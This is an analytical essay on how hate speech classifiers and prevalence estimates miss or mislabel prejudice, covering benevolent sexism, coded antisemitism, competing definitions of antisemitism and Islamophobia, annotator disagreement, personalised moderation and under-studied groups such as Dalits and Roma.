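Psychologists distinguish hostile sexism, which degrades women, from benevolent sexism, which presents them as pure and in need of men's protection. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that benevolent sexism feels positive to the person who holds it, although it implies that women are weak and less competent. People who score high on one also tend to score high on the other.

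The invented sentence "Women are too kind for politics, and men should spare them the cruelty of it" describes women only in favourable terms, but uses the praise to exclude them from politics. A classifier has to recognise how the praise is used, because praising a woman's kindness is not sexist in itself.

*Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) prompts a language model to classify speeches for hostile and benevolent sexism separately, so a speech can receive both labels. The model marks a speech as benevolently sexist only if the speaker attributes admired traits to women as a class and uses them to justify restricting women's roles. It then labels the subtype by the belief expressed, which can be that men should protect women or decide for them, that women have a moral purity men lack, or that men are incomplete without a woman's love.

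Tests of sexism detection point to the same weakness, though they rarely isolate benevolent sexism. Of the 20,000 comments in the Explainable Detection of Online Sexism (EDOS) dataset, 2,140 fall into its two subtler categories, one for implicit sexism and stereotypes and the other for comments that deny or justify discrimination. According to *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* (2024), entrants in a 2023 competition found these two categories the hardest to classify. Both mix several kinds of sexism, so scores on them don't measure how often classifiers miss sexist praise.

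*Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa* (2025) similarly reports good results overall for this West African language, but difficulty with subtle wording. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) reports that systems that rely on the vocabulary of open sexism can also mistake objections to sexism for sexism.

### Why balancing and swapping names do not help

Many of the mitigation methods described earlier rely on a comment naming a group. Counterfactual data augmentation works by swapping identity terms, so it can't change a comment that has none. Balancing and reweighting treat such a comment as background, like comments about the weather or football. If annotators also missed its meaning, it is labeled harmless.

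Fairness measures have the same gap. In this invented example, a classifier misses 10% of the hateful comments that name their target and 60% of those that do not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments that name the group | 900 | 500 |
| Hateful comments that do not | 100 | 500 |
| Missed, group named | 90 | 50 |
| Missed, group not named | 60 | 300 |
| FNR for comments that name the group | 10% | 10% |
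| FNR for all hateful comments | 15% | 35% |

In a test that sorts comments by identity term, the classifier would appear to protect both groups equally. Human annotators can assign comments to a group without relying on its name, as they did for Civil Comments, but only if they recognise the code or stereotype.

Mihaljević and Steffen added the hashtag "#Juden" ("#Jews") to 679 German posts about antisemitism and changed nothing else. The share that Perspective scored above 0.5 for toxicity rose from 49% to 68%. Training a classifier to ignore the group's name would make it score such posts more consistently, but would not teach it to recognize antisemitic stereotypes.

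### Why prevalence estimates share the blind spot

Researchers also use classifiers to estimate how common hatred is. Wiedemann and Wehrend applied gpt-oss 120b to 125,718 posts from the three months before and after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. It labelled about 1.7% of the Facebook posts and 15.9% of the Telegram posts antisemitic. But the researchers collected only posts with words such as "Jude" (Jew), "Israel" or "Zion", which they acknowledge may leave out some antisemitism.

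In Mihaljević and Steffen's Telegram sample, which came from selected channels rather than a keyword search, 49% of the posts about antisemitism were encoded. A search for words about Jews and Israel would miss most of the encoded posts, so the loss could be large. The encoded share may have been lower after October 7, when Israel was at the centre of the debate. It may also differ between Facebook and Telegram, which would distort the comparison between them.

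If a classifier's error rates are known, one can correct its estimate:

true share = (flagged share − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

The formula works only if the error rates come from posts like those in the estimate. The published results for gpt-oss 120b imply a false positive rate of about 17% on the 803 test posts. The model flagged a smaller share of posts than that on both platforms, so the formula would give a negative prevalence of antisemitism. The test posts were evidently much harder to classify than ordinary ones, because the researchers had selected many of them because they resembled antisemitism. Even with suitable error rates, the formula could not account for posts that the search never collected.

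Comparisons between groups also become less accurate. In the example above, each group received 1,000 hateful comments, but a researcher who searched by group name and counted the flagged comments would find 810 against A and 450 against B, and might conclude that B faces about half as much hatred as A.

Looking for new code words only partly solves the problem. Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues (2024) look for unfamiliar terms in posts that contain known antisemitic expressions (*Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media*). This can find codes that appear alongside older ones, but not the codes of communities that have stopped using the older ones.

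People who know the coded language could read a random sample of posts to estimate how much hate a keyword search misses. But if one post in a hundred is hateful, they would have to read about 10,000 posts to find 100 examples, and far more to compare several groups.

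## Disputed definitions, annotator disagreement and missing groups

A classifier's error rate is how often its answers differ from the labels people assigned. But people may dispute what counts as hatred of a group, the label may depend on who assigns it, and some groups have hardly any labelled data. A measured gap between groups can therefore come from the labels instead of the classifier.

Even general definitions of hate speech differ. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) prompted language models with several definitions. One covers any content that conveys "malevolent intentions toward a group or an individual", which would include a threat against a landlord. Another also requires the hostility to be motivated by characteristics attributed to a group, which would exclude most such threats. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification*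 (2025) warns that the same label can therefore mean different things in different datasets. Definitions are most disputed where hostility to a group overlaps with a political or religious argument.

### Antisemitism and speech about Israel

The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental organisation, adopted the most widely used definition of antisemitism. IHRA (2016) describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward ..." and adds eleven examples, seven of which concern Israel. Scholars who found this unclear and too focused on Israel proposed *The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* (2021) as an alternative. It defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews". *A General Framework for Defining Antisemitism* (Dayan, 2026) also discusses the politician Natan Sharansky's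 test, which has three criteria: delegitimization, double standards and demonization.

The IHRA definition and the Jerusalem Declaration both classify Holocaust denial and myths of secret Jewish power as antisemitic, but they differ on some speech about Israel.

| Speech or action | IHRA definition | Jerusalem Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Blaming Jews in general for what Israel does | Listed as an example | Antisemitic |
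| Using the blood libel to describe Israel | Listed as an example | Antisemitic |
| Calling the existence of a State of Israel racist | Listed as an example | Opposing Zionism is not antisemitic on its face, but denying Jews in Israel equal rights is |
| Comparing Israeli policy to that of the Nazis | Listed as an example | Not mentioned |
| Holding Israel to a double standard | Listed as an example | Not antisemitic in itself |
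| Comparing Israel to apartheid South Africa | Not mentioned | Not antisemitic in itself |
| Boycotting Israel | Not mentioned | Not antisemitic in itself |

The IHRA definition and the Jerusalem Declaration both call for judgement in context. IHRA says that its examples "could" be antisemitic, depending on the context, and that criticism of Israel similar to that of any other country is not. *Redefining antisemitism* (2026) defends this conditional wording as a prompt for closer examination and calls the Jerusalem Declaration far more prescriptive. The declaration argues that an unclear definition causes confusion, and that people need room to argue about the future of Israel and Palestine.

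A classifier has to label every post, so "could be antisemitic" must become yes or no. Wiedemann and Wehrend used the IHRA definition for their German posts. They argue that the Jerusalem Declaration is hard to automate because it depends on context and intent that the text seldom reveals. IHRA's examples also depend on context, but the researchers resolved many of these cases in advance by writing a codebook with more specific categories.

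Supporters also argue that the people under attack should have a say in the definition. The European Commission claims that the vast majority of European Jews regard IHRA's examples as antisemitic, and cites a 2018 survey of more than 16,000 Jews. In *Does the IHRA working definition of antisemitism reflect the views of most European Jews?*, a report for the European Middle East Project, Miller (2024) found that the survey covered only two of the eleven examples and part of a third, none of them among the most disputed. Most respondents considered those three antisemitic, but the survey does not show what they think of the others.

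### How the definition changes the labels

Wiedemann and Wehrend's codebook has 26 categories, and their test posts received about 470 category labels. Of these, 57 were for comparisons to apartheid or colonialism, calls for a boycott, and double standards, none of which is antisemitic in itself under the Jerusalem Declaration. Another 61 were for accusing Israel of genocide. The declaration does not mention this accusation, but it allows evidence-based criticism of Israel's conduct in Gaza, even if it is excessive. About a quarter of the labels could therefore depend on the definition of antisemitism. A smaller share of posts might change from antisemitic to harmless, because some posts have several labels.

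The genocide label also depends on a disputed fact. Wiedemann and Wehrend acknowledge that more and more observers believe Israel's actions in Gaza meet the criteria for genocide, but argue that this was probably not yet true in their study period, which ended in January 2024. The same sentence could thus be antisemitic if posted during that period and defensible a year later. Genocide accusations were the most common category on Facebook after October 7, so part of the measured rise there depends on this judgement.

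Annotators can agree on a label even when the public disputes it. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. In this study, kappa was 0.92 for comparisons to the Nazis, 0.82 for accusations of genocide and 0.75 for comparisons to apartheid, but only 0.38 for portraying Jews or Israelis as evil and 0.30 for portraying them as deceitful. The language model gpt-oss 120b, which did badly on those two portrayals, had an F1 score of 0.75 for apartheid comparisons. Words such as "apartheid" probably make the disputed categories easy to recognise. High agreement shows that people can apply a category consistently, but not that it belongs in a definition of antisemitism.

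The choice of definition matters less for some collections of posts. *Unpacking antisemitic narratives about the Hamas attack and the Israel-Hamas Conflict* (Rose, Davey and colleagues, 2023) sorted 1,000 YouTube comments that a classifier had flagged as antisemitic. Only 4% denied Jewish self-determination, called Israel a racist endeavour or blamed Jews collectively for Israel's actions. Comparisons to the Nazis made up another 8%. Most of the comments contained conspiracy theories, religious myths or calls for violence, which are antisemitic under either definition. But the analysts excluded ambiguous phrases unless there were other signs of intent, which lowers the share of disputed cases.

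Changing a definition can also make the amount of hatred appear to change. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that monitors antisemitism, counted just over 3,000 incidents in the three months after October 7, 360% more than a year earlier. The Forward reported that the ADL had broadened its criteria to include rallies with anti-Zionist slogans, which seem to account for about 1,317 of the incidents. Without them, the total would be more than two and a half times the previous year's, rather than more than four and a half times. According to Fortune (2026), incidents related to Israel or Zionism made up 58% of the ADL's count for 2024 and 45% for 2025. Many of these may be antisemitic under both definitions, since an attack on a synagogue can also relate to Israel.

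An invented example shows the effect on error rates. Of 1,000 posts, 100 are antisemitic under both a narrow and a wide definition, 60 only under the wide one and 840 under neither. Two classifiers each flag 90 of the 100 clear cases and 20 of the 840 harmless posts. Classifier A also flags 48 of the 60 disputed posts, while classifier B flags 6.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| FNR, wide definition | 13.8% | 40.0% |
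| FPR, wide definition | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| FNR, narrow definition | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| FPR, narrow definition | 7.6% | 2.9% |

B protects Jews much less than A does under the wide definition, while A wrongly flags more than twice as many posts as B does under the narrow one. Reporting both sets of figures would show how much of a gap depends on the definition.

Researchers often remove the disputed cases instead. Halevy and colleagues dropped reports of campus incidents that had only anti-Israel labels and kept those that both definitions cover. GPT-4o recognised about 94% of the remaining 4,410 as antisemitic, but this is weak evidence of how it would classify disputed speech.

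Jikeli, Karali and colleagues (2023), in *Antisemitic Messages?*, built the tweet collection that was later extended for the test of eight language models described earlier. Their annotators had to choose the part of the IHRA definition that a tweet matched, but could record that they disagreed with the definition in that case, which kept their own views separate from the label. The researchers then dropped the few tweets on which two annotators still disagreed after discussion. Of the 1,250 antisemitic tweets in the first version, 467 came from a search for "ZioNazi", so scores on this collection depend heavily on one insult that compares Zionists to Nazis.

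When Patel and colleagues asked the eight models they tested to define antisemitism, five referred to the IHRA definition, so leaving the definition out of a prompt does not make a model neutral. A site that wants a different definition has to state it and test whether the model follows it.

### Criticism of Islam and immigration policy

The same problem arises with Islam, as these invented sentences show:

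- "Islamic inheritance law is unfair to women" criticises a religious rule.
- "Muslims are a danger to women" attacks people.
- "We must drive Islam out of Europe" names only the religion, but acting on it would mean driving out Muslims.

In 2018 a group of British MPs proposed defining Islamophobia as a type of racism that targets "expressions of Muslimness or perceived Muslimness". Critics feared this would restrict criticism of Islamic teachings, including criticism by former Muslims. Supporters replied that the definition protects people, and that hostility to Muslims often focuses on visible signs of their faith, such as headscarves.

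Both concerns apply to a classifier. One that treats every attack on Islam as an attack on Muslims silences critics of the religion, some of whom are Muslim, while one that ignores everything said about Islam lets people avoid moderation by writing "Islam" when they mean Muslims. Meta faces a similar choice with the word "Zionist". *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it prohibits the word in hate speech when it stands for Jews or Israelis. Applying that rule still requires someone to decide when the word has that meaning.

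Voters need to be able to demand fewer visas or more deportations, even in harsh terms, because immigration is a matter of government policy. But the people they discuss often cannot vote, and calling them vermin adds nothing to an argument about visas. Some statements are harder to label. "Stop immigration from Somalia, because Somalis are violent" is both a policy demand and a generalisation about a people. A researcher who labels it hateful will measure different error rates for the same classifier than one who labels it political.

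### Who assigns the label

Even with a fixed definition, ratings depend on the annotators. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) compared annotators' ratings of posts with their identities and beliefs. Conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels could therefore miss more hatred of Black people and wrongly flag more posts in African American English.

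For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues had African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters from neither group judge the same comments. The raters' identity significantly affected how they rated comments related to identity. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues found that annotators' labels were associated with their stereotypes about the targeted groups, and that a classifier's errors were associated with stereotypes in ordinary language.

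When annotators disagree, most datasets keep only the majority label. In this invented example, five people, one of whom is disabled, label three posts about disabled people.

| Post | Disabled annotator | Four other annotators | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open threat | Hateful | 4 hateful | Hateful |
| A condescending compliment | Hateful | 1 hateful, 3 harmless | Harmless |
| A joke that reclaims a slur | Harmless | 3 hateful, 1 harmless | Hateful |

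The majority label matches the disabled annotator's view only when nearly all the annotators share it. Scored against those labels, a classifier that always agreed with this annotator would be right on one post out of three, with a false positive for the compliment and a false negative for the joke.

Random recruitment does not prevent this. If a group makes up 2% of annotators, about 10% of random five-person panels will include at least one member of the group, and about one in 13,000 will have a majority from it.

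Researchers can keep the individual ratings instead. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) predict which group a text targets and how annotators from that group would rate it. Their method predicted individual ratings 22% better than their baseline. Such a method can preserve a minority's view, but *Personalization up to a Point* (Moscato, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that ratings also vary within demographic groups, and that a person's past ratings seem to predict their judgements better than demographic information does.

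### Legal limits on personalised moderation

If people disagree about what is hateful, a site could let each user decide what to see. Moscato and colleagues tested this with a classifier that had a shared part and a separate output for each annotator. It matched individual annotators' labels better than a classifier trained on majority labels. Its F1 score, averaged over both labels, was 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the majority-label classifier.

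The problem came from the most lenient annotators, the roughly 4% who had rated more than half of their texts as harmless when the most common label was hateful. On HateCheck, the personalised classifier caught 87% of the hateful sentences when it predicted the views of other annotators, but only 42% when it predicted the views of the lenient ones. The sentences it missed included threats that the majority classifier caught.

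To set a lower limit, Moscato and colleagues added a second classifier, GPT-4o-mini with a prompt based on European Union law. It overruled the personalised classifier when it was confident enough that a text was illegal hate speech. On HateCheck, this raised the F1 score for the lenient annotators by more than 30 points. The system's agreement with users' own labels changed by less than 1% on average.

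The legal passage they quote in their prompt prohibits incitement to violence or hatred based on race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. They write that it protects every group in HateCheck, but women, gay people, trans people and disabled people are not on that list. GPT-4o-mini caught 99.6% of HateCheck's hateful sentences, so it must have protected these groups too. A system that followed the passage strictly would always block incitement against Muslims but let each user decide about incitement against women. Some EU countries have broader laws, and the United States has no equivalent.

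Personalised moderation also protects only the person who uses it. If a Muslim user hides anti-Muslim posts, other users can still see them, share them and act on them.

### Caste and Roma people

Some groups rarely appear in the data. HateCheck covers seven groups and ToxiGen covers 13, but neither includes Dalits, who are at the bottom of the hereditary caste system found mainly in South Asia, or the Roma, a large ethnic minority spread across Europe. A system can therefore do well on both benchmarks without anyone knowing how it treats these two groups.

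Where data exists, it often combines these groups with others. A 2024 competition on Tamil social media posts used one label for hatred based on caste or migration, so the best system's F1 score of about 0.8 does not show how well it recognised hatred based on caste. In 2018, Sanguinetti, Poletto and colleagues published a collection of about 6,000 Italian tweets covering immigrants, Muslims and Roma. A competition that year used 4,000 tweets from this work, with one hate speech label for all three groups, and the best F1 score was also about 0.8.

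A combined score can hide a large gap between groups. If 10% of the hateful posts in a test target Roma, a classifier that catches only 35% of those posts but 85% of the others still catches 80% overall.

Methods developed for better-studied groups and languages may not work for others. A surname, an occupation or a reference to India's quotas for disadvantaged castes can show that a post is about caste even if it names no caste, so a search for identity terms would miss it. "Gypsy" is an insult in some places and a name people use for themselves in others. Researchers could fill HateCheck's templates with "Dalits" and "Roma" as an easy first test, but generic sentences would leave out these specific forms of abuse. A proper test would need posts in the relevant languages and annotators who know how people express this prejudice.

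### The same rules for everyone or more protection for some

Platforms also have to decide whether to treat all groups equally. In December 2020 the Washington Post reported that Facebook was changing its automated systems to give priority to attacks on Black people, Muslims, Jews, LGBTQ people and people of more than one race. The systems would no longer automatically delete many insults against white people, men and Americans, though Facebook's written rules still prohibited these insults and users could report them.

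David Rozado reported in 2023 that OpenAI's moderation system flagged negative statements about women more often than the same statements about men, and those about Democrats more often than those about Republicans. He also tested statements about the wealthy. Rules that protect only certain characteristics can explain why a system doesn't flag insults against the wealthy, but not why it treats statements about women and men differently, unless the developer meant to protect women more.

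In January 2025 Meta relaxed its rules on topics such as immigration and gender, saying that it had removed too much harmless speech. It also began to rely more on user reports for less severe violations. The new written rules gave some groups less protection than others, because they allowed users to call people mentally ill on the basis of gender or sexual orientation but not religion or race.

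The effect on hatred is disputed. The Nexus Project, which studies antisemitism, opened new Instagram accounts in 2026 and found that their feeds became almost entirely antisemitic after less than an hour of watching antisemitic videos. Harrison Dupré reports similar results from her own test. Meta replied that it had removed no protections specific to antisemitism, and that the prevalence of hateful content had stayed consistent since 2025. Neither test compared Instagram before and after the change, so neither can show how much the change contributed.

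How a platform categorises a post can matter as much as which group it targets. The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* describes advice that CyberWell, which tracks online antisemitism, sent to Meta's Oversight Board in October 2026. CyberWell's founder said that platforms struggle to distinguish the scapegoating of Jews from misinformation, which they moderate differently.

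The case for identical rules is that people have an equal claim to protection, whatever group they belong to. Users can understand such rules and check whether a platform follows them, for example with identity-swap tests. Unequal rules require someone to rank groups by vulnerability, and the ranking changes from place to place. Christians are a majority in the United States but a persecuted minority in some other countries, where a rule based on American history could leave them with less protection.

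One argument for extra protection is that the same words can do more harm to some groups than to others. A threat is more frightening to people who have recently faced violence because of their group, and a small minority may receive far more abuse per person than a majority does. Identical rules also protect groups unequally if the classifier misses more hatred of one group. And when reviewers cannot read everything, they have to choose what to review first.

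Extra protection can also harm the group it is meant to help. Suppose that p is the calibrated probability that a post is hateful, h is the harm of missing a hateful post and r is the harm of removing an acceptable one. Removal does less expected harm when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × r, which gives the threshold

p > r / (r + h)

If missing a hateful post and removing an acceptable one are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If missing hatred of a particular group is four times as harmful, the threshold for posts about that group falls to 0.2. The site then catches more hatred of the group, but it also removes more acceptable posts about it, many of them by the group's own members. Sending posts that score between 0.2 and 0.5 to human reviewers avoids some of these removals if the reviewers recognise reclaimed slurs and other speech within the group.
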